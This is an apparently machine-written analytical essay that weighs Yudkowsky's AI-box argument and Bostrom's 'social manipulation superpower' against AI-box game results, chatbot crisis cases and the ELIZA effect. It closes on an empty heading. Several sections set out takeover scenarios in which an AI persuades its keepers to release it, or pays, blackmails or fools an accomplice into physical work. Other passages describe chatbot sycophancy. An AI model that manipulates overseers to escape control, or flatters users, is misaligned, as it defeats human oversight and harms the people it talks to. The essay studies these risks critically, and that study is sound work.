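# Early predictions that AI would talk people into action, compared with what chatbots have done

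## What was predicted, and how it can be tested

Since the early 2000s, some writers on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a sufficiently capable AI could affect the world by talking people into acting for it, even without a body, a weapon or an internet connection. Programs that converse fluently are now in everyday use, and since 2021 relatives, doctors and journalists have linked some of them to delusions, suicides and acts of violence. We can now compare the early argument with this record, though the comparison is awkward because the early writers had a very different machine in mind.

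The best-known predictions were about superintelligence, but the evidence comes from today's language-model chatbots. A superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field, including social skill. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next, and its developers then train it further to answer users in conversation. Many of these chatbots show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support.

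### A sealed computer and its keepers

The dispute began with a safety proposal for an AI that may be smarter than its makers and whose intentions nobody can yet verify. The team would run it on a sealed computer that could only exchange typed messages with its programmers. They could question it for as long as they liked and release it only once they were convinced it was safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, presented his prediction in 2002 as a short invented dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in a sealed computer. The other says this might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people, would convince its keepers to let it out. The first speaker does not see how talk alone could make him release it if he didn't want to. The second replies, "It would make you want to let it out," and makes the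 stronger claim that such a mind could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

The prediction covers people who have made up their minds in advance, as well as the gullible and the unlucky. It is also about what people can be persuaded to choose. Yudkowsky later tried this out in AI-box experiments, text role-plays in which one person plays the confined AI and another, the Gatekeeper, alone decides whether to release it. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Under his rules, the AI wins only if the Gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. The AI does not win by tricking the Gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting him to accept a complex blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

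In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he summed up the reasoning in a stock reply that humans are not secure systems. A locked-down computer accepts only a short list of commands, but a person who has agreed to read messages has no such list and cannot survey in advance every message that might change his mind. If a keeper can't imagine being persuaded, that reflects the limits of his imagination, and a much cleverer mind may think of a message that he couldn't.

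This argument doesn't show how likely a decisive message is. Nobody can rule one out, but it does not follow that one exists for every keeper, and a keeper who has decided to refuse whatever he reads need not weigh arguments at all. How far a machine could surpass the best human persuaders depends on people as much as on machines, so reasoning about machine intelligence alone won't settle the question.

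### The social manipulation superpower

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the stock reply, that an AI could talk people into action, part of a detailed scenario. In chapter six he asks whether a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control of the world could do so. He identifies six tasks that would matter: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. A system that is good enough at any of these has the corresponding "superpower". The social manipulation superpower relies on social and psychological modelling, manipulation and rhetoric. Bostrom gives it three uses: recruiting human support, persuading gatekeepers to release a confined AI, and persuading states and organisations to adopt some course of action.

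Whether an AI has a "superpower" in social manipulation depends on how its skill compares with that of other agents, including the people it is trying to influence. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter, describes all six superpowers as abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, but the book applies that stricter test only to self-improvement, technological research and economic productivity. Both standards are high enough that an AI could have superhuman persuasion, the ability to change beliefs or behaviour more effectively than the best human persuaders, and still lack the decisive advantage that Bostrom has in mind.

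In 2014, Bostrom thought that people pictured AI as bookish and socially clumsy because they were looking at the computers of the time. A system good enough at improving its own intelligence, he argued, could build whatever abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. He suggested that its lead over humans could be more like an average human's lead over a beetle or a worm than a scientific genius's lead over an average human.

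In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater power. He pointed out that brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might therefore be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful. Davis was not writing about persuasion, but his objection applies to it too, because the listener's mind may limit what a speaker can achieve, however clever the speaker is. The comparison with beetles does not answer this objection, because people do not influence beetles by persuading them.

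In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI uses persuasion for two purposes that require very different amounts of skill. A confined AI may have to win over its gatekeepers to gain access to the internet, and later it may need people to do physical work for it. Bostrom illustrates the physical work with an example from Yudkowsky, in which the AI designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive by courier. Designing the proteins takes superhuman ability, but Bostrom remarks that the skills needed to get a gullible internet user to follow simple instructions are on display every day all over the world. The AI would probably need only one pliable accomplice, whom it could reach through an ordinary screen.

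Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom suggests that a state with a vast technological lead might get other nations to disarm by persuading most of their people with an extremely effective propaganda campaign. In this scenario, a government uses the technology to pursue its own aim.

Bostrom discusses confinement in a separate chapter on controlling AI. He accepts physical isolation as an extra precaution because it is easy, suits many designs and is unlikely to backfire, though it makes the machine less useful. But programmers have to communicate with the system while they develop it, as does its owner afterwards, and physical isolation doesn't prevent the AI from manipulating them. Restricting the AI to text would make manipulation slightly harder by ruling out emotive sound and imagery, and restricting it to single yes-or-no answers would make it harder still. A completely isolated machine would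 have no effect on the outside world, so it would be of hardly any use.

*Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason magazine's review of the book, presents Bostrom as thinking that the AI would eventually get out. In the passage itself, he claims only that confinement has failed if the AI can persuade or trick a gatekeeper. He plainly thinks this condition is likely to be met, but he gives no probability, and the book contains no evidence about how often determined people give in.

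In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) had already examined the Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. They concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and that physical controls are always worth having but are not enough. Their worry partly overlaps with Yudkowsky's. An Oracle AI affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, so it might talk one of them into doing something. It might also give a flawed or dangerous answer that a reader carries out in good faith, without having changed their mind about anything. Yudkowsky's rules exclude this second possibility, the blueprint case.

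### Six parts of the claim

These texts make several claims, and a real case can match only some of them. It helps to ask separately who has the aim, who the target is, what means the AI uses, how long it takes, what it leads the target to do, and for whose benefit.

| Part | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The AI's own: to get out | The AI's own: long-term goals that need human help at some stage |
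| Target | A keeper with sole power of release, resolved to refuse | Gatekeepers; any gullible internet user; states and organisations |
| Means | Text alone, method unspecified | Psychological modelling, manipulation, rhetoric; for an accomplice, also money, blackmail or a cover story |
| Time | No forecast | No forecast |
| Act | Voluntary release of the AI | Release; physical work for the AI; changes of policy |
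| Beneficiary | The AI | The AI |

The AI's aim is the most important part of the prediction because the other parts depend on it. In both versions, the AI has a goal and chooses its words to achieve it. This is targeted persuasion, in which a speaker chooses messages to lead a particular person to a belief or act decided on in advance. A chatbot can also influence people without a plan, through a habit it picked up in training. Or the plan may belong to someone else, such as the company that runs the chatbot or a user who wants help talking himself into something.

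Neither author describes an AI that gets its way by agreeing with people, but flattery is a form of manipulation and could be a tactic within the skills Bostrom lists. Evidence that chatbots influence people through flattery would therefore not be enough to show that he was wrong. We would also need to know whether the flattery served a goal beyond the conversation.

The texts give almost no indication of how long persuasion would take. Yudkowsky asked for at least two hours in his role-plays, partly because typing is slow, but a human was playing the AI, so it would be unfair to read this as a forecast of how quickly a superintelligence would work. He describes a keeper whose resolve gives way during a conversation, which suggests something faster than months of daily use but doesn't rule out persuasion that takes months.

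In the predictions, the AI always talks people into doing things because those things are useful to it. When someone harms himself after long conversations with a chatbot, the harm is grave but does not benefit the chatbot. Such a case can be as serious as anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom feared and still be a poor match for what they described.

Each part of a prediction can then receive one of four verdicts. It is matched if documented cases or experiments show what was predicted, and partly matched if they show it only in some people, in a weaker form, or with an element missing. It is contradicted if the effect came about in a way the prediction excludes, or without something the prediction treated as necessary. It is untested if the predicted conditions have not arisen or nobody has examined them. An absence of cases counts as a contradiction only if the prediction implied that there should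 have been some by now.

### What present chatbots can test

Much of the original claim has to stay classed as untested because it is conditional. Yudkowsky and Bostrom said that if a mind is far above the human level, it can do these things. No chatbot in public use is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, so a chatbot's failure to persuade a determined person doesn't refute the claim. Yudkowsky's dialogue allowed for this from the start by granting that a sealed computer might hold an AI duller than a human. But because no existing machine could refute the claim, the fact that it hasn't been refuted is not evidence for it.

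Successes are more informative than failures, because if a weaker system can achieve something through text alone, a stronger one probably could too, provided it faces the same sort of person. Winning over a lonely user who has talked to a chatbot every night for months is only weak evidence that a system could win over a programmer who has been warned about it.

Some later forecasts avoid this difficulty. Between 2020 and 2023, several writers made predictions about ordinary chatbots, and the behaviour of those chatbots can be direct evidence against the predictions. The older argument also relies on weaker claims that can be tested now, including the claim that text alone can move people to grave acts. The relevant evidence includes crisis cases, which are documented delusions, suicides, acts of violence or breakdowns in which chatbot conversations are said to have played a part. People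 who are already in crisis also talk to chatbots, so a death after a long conversation does not by itself show that the conversation contributed. Showing that requires further evidence, such as the content of the messages, the person's earlier history and a comparison with people who did not use a chatbot.

Not all the early writers made the other weaker claim, that moving people in this way takes exceptional skill. Yudkowsky's exemption for dull machines suggests something like it, at least for persuading a determined gatekeeper. Bostrom thought an AI would need a superpower to persuade its gatekeepers, but that everyday cunning would be enough to win over an accomplice. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had warned since the 1960s that people attribute minds to very simple programs.

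A reader commenting on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, goes further than Bostrom. The commenter imagines a likeable AI, not necessarily a clever one, to which several talented people grow attached. They then do difficult, coordinated work to gain power for it, possibly without its encouragement. This is speculation, with no case behind it. But it suggests that an AI could have a large effect without being a skilled persuader, whereas the picture of the master persuader linked the two. Chatbots with very many users are a fair test of whether this happens in practice. If it does, the finding will concern people who liked or needed the program before it asked them for anything. Yudkowsky's claim was about someone in a different position, a keeper who starts the conversation determined to refuse.

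## The target: gatekeepers who had resolved to refuse

The keeper in Yudkowsky's dialogue should be the hardest person for an AI to win over, because he knows the danger and has already decided to refuse. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky tested such people in the AI-box experiment, playing the AI himself. His first opponents had said they couldn't imagine anything that even a transhuman AI might say to change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list at the time that the point was to show they were wrong.

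One clear counterexample would be enough for that. The game was never meant to measure how often gatekeepers give in, and most of the later argument about it comes from people treating it as if it were.

### The rules

The two players meet in a private text channel and talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote out the full protocol after his second game, and most of its rules stop either side from winning in a way that wouldn't settle the dispute.

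The person playing the AI may not bring in anything from the real world. He can promise the Gatekeeper riches inside the story, but he can't offer real payment, from himself or anyone else, or make real threats. The only real money is a sum the players agree on beforehand, which the AI player pays if he fails. He may lie and manipulate within the conversation, but he wins only if the Gatekeeper knowingly chooses to let him out.

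The Gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time. He may not walk away and listen to music, or arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed the first time it asks to be released. He also can't stall by making demands that nobody could act out. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both treat the cure as real. If he wants a week to think, the players skip ahead a week. He plays a single person who has both the power and the recognised right to release the AI, so persuading a night janitor with a phone would be a different test. He can't consult his friends or insist that the AI address a committee.

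In return, the Gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. He can argue, be illogical, drop out of character or just keep saying no. The AI player decides what every test of the AI reveals, even an inspection of its source code, but the Gatekeeper can ignore the results, and he has the final say in any dispute about the rules. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that both sides should have a decent chance of winning in ordinary role-playing, but he did not intend this game to be fair. If the AI's side had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a proper answer to the question.

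Afterwards the players may reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. In July 2002, someone on the list asked to read the first two conversations, and Yudkowsky refused. He expected readers of the transcript to conclude that they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument, and he thought it would be harder for them to conclude this if they didn't know what had happened.

Yudkowsky's first two opponents, whose decisions made the game famous, had agreed only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum, so the bans on stalling and on asking friends did not apply to them. Yudkowsky says that he chose to follow the AI's rules in those games, and that he wished he had thought of the Gatekeeper's rules sooner.

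### Five games for money

Yudkowsky listed the first two results alongside the protocol and described the other three in *Shut up and do the impossible*.

| Game | Gatekeeper | Stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he fails | Released the AI |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he fails | Released the AI |
| Third game | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars, which the Gatekeeper pays if he gives in | Released the AI |
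| Fourth game | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars, on the same terms | Refused |
| Fifth game | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars, on the same terms | Refused |

Russell and McFadzean gave up a small prize by releasing the AI, but the players after 2002 stood to lose larger sums of their own money. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who really advocated confining a transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. The later challengers seemed to him merely curious, but the money tempted him, so he played them after checking that they could afford to lose it. He stopped after the two defeats because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

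Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, later said that he went into the third game intending to be indifferent to the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a real motive outside the game to win, whether money or status, and that beating Shulman had made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the next two challenges. After letting the AI out, Shulman still favoured confinement where it makes sense, and said the games showed neither that Yudkowsky was inhumanly persuasive nor that confinement wouldn't work.

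Shulman's explanation fits all five results, but with so few games the fit could easily be chance. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, both low-stakes games would still be wins three times in ten.

A large bet may also not make the game more realistic. A Gatekeeper with thousands of dollars at risk has a reason to refuse even if he has come to believe that release would be right within the story. A real keeper would have no side bet, but he would have much to fear if he misjudged the AI and much to gain if it was as benign as it claimed. A ten-dollar game doesn't give the player either of those motives.

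### Games by other people

The best-documented of the later players calls himself Tuxedage. After losing once as the AI, he reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), one as the Gatekeeper and one as the AI. His opponent when he played the AI was a man known as SoundLogic, who had won all his previous games as Gatekeeper and lost $40 by giving in. SoundLogic had first put his chance of losing at 1%, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. When someone on the forum later asked whether he stood by his decision, he said that after a fair bit of thought he didn't, although it had been more than a momentary lapse.

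Tuxedage then lost to two Gatekeepers who paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in all if they had released him. One held out for two and a half hours and the other for five. Beforehand, one had given him a 2% chance of winning and the other less than 1%. Afterwards, one thought he would beat an average person 80% of the time and the other 90%. Tuxedage wondered whether they were rationalising what they had paid for.

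Like Yudkowsky, he won against a player with little money at stake and lost to two players with much more. But he had also let one of those two decide what was true inside the story, which is normally the AI player's job, and the other had studied his published accounts. He later beat another anonymous Gatekeeper, which brought his record as the AI to two wins in five games. He had also won one game as Gatekeeper.

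In 2015 two people who had role-played together for years published the log of their game. The Gatekeeper had given the AI no chance of winning. He let it out after two hours and 32 minutes, which was two minutes past the agreed limit because he hadn't looked at the clock. A third person reviewed the log and counted it as a win for the AI. Her one reservation was that the AI may have seemed more trustworthy because the players had agreed on a story in which a competent team had built it.

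A software engineer, Datawitch, describes a more recent loss in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability, but gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

These accounts are a poor guide to how often the AI wins. In 2013 Tuxedage knew of a great many games, but the only winning AI players he knew of were Yudkowsky and himself. He called such wins the exception, and in his advice to players, he assumed that the Gatekeeper should win by default.

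### What the games can prove

The most common objection is to the secrecy. An outsider who hears only that the AI won can't tell whether the Gatekeeper yielded to something a real AI could have said. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested that the AI player might have offered a bribe in private, or might have persuaded the Gatekeeper to announce a release because the news would make people take AI risk more seriously. Shulman had a good answer to the suspicion of collusion in Yudkowsky's case. If Yudkowsky had arranged his wins, he probably wouldn't have gone on to lose two games played for thousands of dollars.

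Independent readers can deal with most of the rest. The same commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether anything of that kind had happened. Tuxedage had already shown the logs of two of his games, including the win over SoundLogic, to a former opponent, who confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. In 2002, Hal Finney, a member of the original mailing list, suggested that the Gatekeeper take questions in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time.

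Publishing everything can change how people play, though. Datawitch had said things in the game that were not for public reading, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A Gatekeeper who knows that strangers will read the log also has a reputation to protect, which is an extra reason to refuse. Secrecy is therefore defensible as part of the experiment, but it prevents outsiders from learning what kind of persuasion worked in Yudkowsky's own games.

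The players were also unusual in that most came from a small community that discussed AI risk and prided itself on following arguments where they led. One forum commenter asked whether such people lose because they are too willing to take arguments seriously, a weakness that most of the population doesn't share. Another pointed out that a two-year-old can resist a far more intelligent adult by sheer pigheadedness. Similarly, one of the Gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage said the skills he had needed had little to do with most forms of intelligence.

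People are also more likely to write about a surprising defeat than a dull victory. A commenter on Datawitch's post who had won as Gatekeeper wondered how many other Gatekeepers had won and never reported it.

Other commenters there thought that Gatekeepers don't care enough. One offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could make him release the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. Datawitch replied that a real Gatekeeper's job would be harder in other ways, because he would have to hold out full-time and indefinitely against an AI that was actually superintelligent and might escape without his consent.

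The protocol also makes the Gatekeeper stay and talk, whereas a real keeper could leave the room or call a colleague. Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's protocol let a Gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites during the game. He banned both in his own games, so his opponents had to engage far more than Yudkowsky's did. One defence of the rule is that a keeper who never reads what the AI writes gets no use out of it. But an organisation that used a confined AI could require several people to approve its release. Yudkowsky proposed variants with a committee of Gatekeepers and left it to others to run them.

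His defenders reply that one honest win is enough. If a person resolves to refuse, believes that no words could move him, and then gives in to an ordinary human, he was wrong about himself, even if other Gatekeepers won without reporting it. Even rare failures matter to anyone who relies on confinement. If a keeper gives in once in a hundred attempts, any safeguard he can switch off is at most 99% reliable against an AI that gets to make the attempt. Shulman answered that other measures can make the attempt less likely.

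The results show that people can be talked out of a firm decision to refuse. They give weaker support to the further claim that a superintelligence would succeed where a human sometimes does. The human player was a much weaker persuader than the machine he stood in for, but the Gatekeeper also had much less reason to refuse, because he knew that typing the words would release nothing. The first difference suggests that a superintelligence would do better than the human player, the second that it would do worse, and nobody knows which is larger. Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal and added that whether anecdotes are better than no evidence was "between you and your philosophy of science".

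### Resolved keepers and unguarded users

The people in the crisis cases had sought the chatbot out, often for company or help, and unlike the gatekeepers, they had no prior decision to defend. They could stop at any time, but many talked to it for weeks.

The Gatekeeper has another advantage over chatbot users, because he knows exactly what he must not do. However confused or upset he becomes, he is safe as long as he doesn't type the words of release. In a long conversation, a user's beliefs can shift a little every night without any message that he would recognise as the moment to refuse. So even if Gatekeepers almost always won, we would learn little about how safe an unguarded user is, because most of the Gatekeeper's protection comes from having resolved to refuse one fixed request.

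The freedom to leave also makes less difference than it seems to. In the game, a rule keeps the Gatekeeper at the keyboard. In ordinary use, people who talk to a chatbot for weeks have found a reason to return. The length of the conversation may therefore be part of the chatbot's effect on them or a sign of how much they needed it in the first place, and a single case seldom shows which. A game with a fixed minimum time can't reproduce people choosing to come back, and the longest of these games lasted about six hours.

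*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, notes that repeated one-to-one conversation allows subtler forms of persuasion. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. As he kept talking to it, he began to suspect that it was sentient, then became sure and went public. Lemoine falls between the two groups. He was examining the system professionally, as a gatekeeper would, but he was looking for prejudice and had not decided beforehand whether the program had feelings. His case suggests that a person who is watching for one danger can still be open to another, but it doesn't show that he would have given way on a question he had already settled.

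The games are still relevant to ordinary users because they show how badly people judge their own resistance. Before playing, four of the Gatekeepers described above estimated their chance of losing at 0%, less than 1%, 1% and 2%, and two of them lost. People choose which games to write up, so these results don't show how often Gatekeepers lose, but they are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a chatbot could never talk them, or someone they know, into something. SoundLogic released the AI in a state of mind that he later disowned, and even a temporary change of mind like his can have lasting effects if the act can't be undone.

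The games can't show that a chatbot caused anyone's delusion or death, or even that it could. The person playing the AI had a goal, prepared for a particular opponent and knew when he had won. A win is evidence about how deliberate pressure works on a reluctant person. A chatbot's influence on someone who welcomes its company may work quite differently.

The crisis cases also don't show that a keeper would give in. At most they show that conversation through a screen contributed to grave acts by people who were not on their guard. They may still be relevant to real keepers, because a real keeper need not resemble the one in the game. Several commenters on Datawitch's post observed that companies connected their AI systems to the internet almost at once, so nobody sits beside a sealed computer with sole power to open it. One of them argued that the nearest equivalent is the employee who reads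 a new model's output and helps decide whether it is safe to release. He thought many such employees overestimate their ability to resist persuasion. An employee like that might have used earlier versions of the system every day for months, and would then make the decision with a regular user's habits and attachments.

Controlled experiments have since used a real AI as the persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four studies that randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. These studies avoid the main weaknesses of the games, which were the human stand-in, the secrecy and the lack of a comparison group. But the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so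 none of them was in the position of a Gatekeeper who knows he is facing an AI and has resolved to refuse it. To test Yudkowsky's claim about such people more directly, someone would have to pit a capable AI against a forewarned opponent with a good deal to lose, and publish the result whoever won.

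## What the user brings: the ELIZA effect

Unlike the people who played the AI in the AI-box games, ELIZA had no goal and couldn't plan, yet people confided in it. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s and published its rules, so we can separate what it did from what its users read into it. Later writers coined the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute understanding, feeling or intention to a program because it converses.

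### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA's users typed sentences on a typewriter linked to a shared computer, which typed its replies on the same machine. As Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA*, the program itself only cut sentences up and put the pieces back together. It took its keywords and rules from a separate script, and the largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking, largely by restating what they say.

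The program read each sentence from left to right, looking for keywords. Some keywords had a rank, and the program tried to build its reply around the highest-ranked one it found. Weizenbaum's example was the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me". If *I* and *everybody* had had the same rank, the program would have started from *I* and merely repeated the statement back. He thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so he gave that word a higher rank. The program then only had to compare the two ranks to ask who the user was thinking of.

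Each keyword had patterns for cutting up the sentence, and each pattern had several templates for building a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum called these two steps decomposition and reassembly. In the conversation he printed as typical, a young woman types that her boyfriend "says I'm depressed much of the time". The only keyword is *I'm*. The program replaces it with *you're*, and a rule attached to that keyword drops everything before it, which leaves *you are depressed much of the time*.

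The program then tries the patterns for the keyword *I* in order. The first requires the word *want* or *need*, so it fails. The second requires *you are*, then any number of words or none, then *sad*, *unhappy*, *depressed* or *sick*. This one fits, so the program copies the matching word into the first frame stored with the pattern and prints, "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED".

The woman answers, "It's true. I am unhappy." The program deletes the first sentence because it contains no keyword. It changes the second to *you are unhappy*, which fits the same pattern as before. It has already used the first frame for that pattern, so it replies with the second, "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY". The program takes the two replies from a list in order, but a reader sees sympathy followed by concern about whether the treatment is working. If the woman had begun by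 typing "I am not depressed", the pattern would also have fitted, with *not* as one of the words in the gap, and the program would have replied that it was sorry to hear she was depressed.

When a sentence contained no keyword, the program usually printed a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON", but it could also use an earlier sentence containing the word *my*, which it had rephrased and stored. Near the end of the conversation the woman types "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. It had found no keyword and printed the stored sentence, but the question looks like a therapist's sudden insight. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every other reply in the conversation responded only to the line just before it, so readers invented any further continuity themselves.

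Nothing in these steps represents depression, the woman or a result that the program should bring about, so the program couldn't choose between two replies by their likely effect on her. Weizenbaum did aim to keep the conversation going, even if the program had to conceal its misunderstandings.

### The speaker's contribution

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, that she also credits her partner with knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, and that the assumption helps her feel heard.

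He also described how the impression survives a bad reply. A speaker who receives a puzzling answer may look for a reading that makes sense of it, and may end up thinking more highly of her partner. But if the excuses she makes for him become too elaborate or start to contradict each other, she may decide that he isn't as clever as she thought. ELIZA's replies quickly got worse once a user stopped talking like a patient. A modern language model stays relevant on far more subjects, so its users presumably meet fewer replies that would make them reconsider.

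*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that the illusion ELIZA created depends on the ordinary process by which people give meaning to whatever they experience. Weizenbaum compared it to a cocktail party, where someone who hasn't quite followed a remark can still give a suitable answer and keep the conversation going. On this view, people don't have to be gullible to be affected, though this doesn't establish how strong the effect can be.

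### How good is the evidence?

The most famous user was Weizenbaum's secretary. According to his 1967 account, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" At the time, he told the story as a sign of how convincing the program's illusion was.

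His tone had changed by 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In it, he recalled being startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. He wrote that he had not realised that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024, *Weizenbaum's secretary*).

The secretary's request doesn't support that conclusion. Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a fixed false belief that resists evidence, and the story contains no false belief. She asked a man to leave while she typed something personal, which shows that she minded what he might read. Someone writing in a diary may ask for the same privacy without thinking that the diary understands. Her request does suggest that she was willing to say private things to a program within minutes.

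Weizenbaum had somewhat better evidence in his 1966 paper, where he reported that some people had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But he gave no numbers and didn't say what those people had been told beforehand. A year later, he explained that a new user was told to imagine having a problem, to pretend to be talking to a psychiatrist and never to leave that role. Some of what looked like belief may therefore have been people following instructions.

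In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum also called many psychiatrists "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. He remembered the researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital as more cautious, and said they helped him resist the others. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture slide about his book, lists a third reaction that shocked him, the belief that ELIZA had solved natural language understanding. The enthusiastic psychiatrists and the people who held this belief overestimated the technology, which doesn't require emotional attachment to it.

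The sample conversation is less reliable than it looks. Berry and Ciston compared several versions and found hand-edited records in the archive. In a copy dated March 1965, the woman says that she might learn to get along with her father, but in the published text she says this about her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation, and they considered whether the "young lady" was a composite. Later writers have often assumed that the young lady was the secretary, though Weizenbaum never said so. The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history* describes another attempt to find the secretary in the archives. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they were almost certain of the secretary's name and were considering how to acknowledge her.

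We know far more about the program. Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout with nearly all of the code among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, and got it running on a simulation of the computer he had used (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). Anyone can now talk to ELIZA, but they can't experience it as users did in 1965, when hardly anyone had exchanged typed sentences with a machine.

Weizenbaum had intended to collect better evidence. In his 1966 paper, he proposed experiments that would make ELIZA's answers steadily worse, to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. He also wanted to know what people would come to believe about the program if the experimenter told them from the start that it was a machine. Shrager argues that ELIZA was meant for this kind of research and that the therapist was only a demonstration. Weizenbaum outlined a second paper on understanding and misunderstanding,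 but as far as Shrager knows, he never finished the paper or ran the experiments.

Others came close to doing so. The researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to keep one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other, and noticed that people kept arguing about whether the computer was intelligent. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how a chatbot gets people to make sense of its replies themselves while giving them the feeling of a real conversation, but he never published this research. The famous claim about normal people therefore rests on what Weizenbaum happened to see and how he described it ten years later.

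### The name, and what it covers

Berry and Ciston trace the term "ELIZA effect", which Weizenbaum did not invent, to two later definitions, but they do not establish who used it first. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described people reading far more understanding than is warranted into computer-generated strings of symbols. Two years later, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, described a tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are and to project our own complexity onto them.

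Both definitions concern a mistake about intelligence. Neither requires the user to love the program, obey it or believe that it is conscious. A person can also talk about a machine as if it had a mind without believing that it does. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, found it convenient to describe his machinery in psychological words, but he meant only mechanical action by them. A user who says that a chatbot "understands me" may be doing the same or may mean it literally, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone.

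Weizenbaum's warnings were broader than the later definitions. In 1966 he observed that people increasingly based important decisions on computer output and had to judge whether to believe it. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create the illusion of understanding, and "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". He added, "A certain danger lurks there." By 1976 he was also worried about emotional involvement. In these two texts he predicted that people would wrongly attribute understanding to programs, misplace their trust in them and become attached to them.

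Weizenbaum did not predict that a user would kill himself or someone else after talking to a program. Today's chatbots have an enormous number of users and can adapt to each one. He had thought about both features but didn't foresee them as dangers. In 1966 he hoped for a successor to ELIZA that would talk with many people and learn something from each. It would slowly build a model of the user, so that if a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program could infer that he was widowed or divorced.

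This improved ELIZA was supposed to challenge people by detecting their contradictions and rationalisations, and Weizenbaum expected that conversations with it would "often turn into arguments". It would also have to reveal what it had misunderstood, which DOCTOR was designed to hide. He imagined a program that knew its user well and disagreed with him. Critics complain that present chatbots, which also know their users well, agree with them instead. DOCTOR neither agrees nor argues in the sample conversation. When the woman tells it that it doesn't argue with her, it asks why she thinks so.

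ELIZA reached a wide audience by accident. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby company, wrote his own version from the published description, and it spread across the ARPAnet, which later became the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed another version, a couple of pages long, which hobbyists typed into their home computers. Shrager thinks it may be the most copied program in history. Those hobbyists could read the whole program, unlike the users Weizenbaum had worried about.

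### Does it help to know how the program works?

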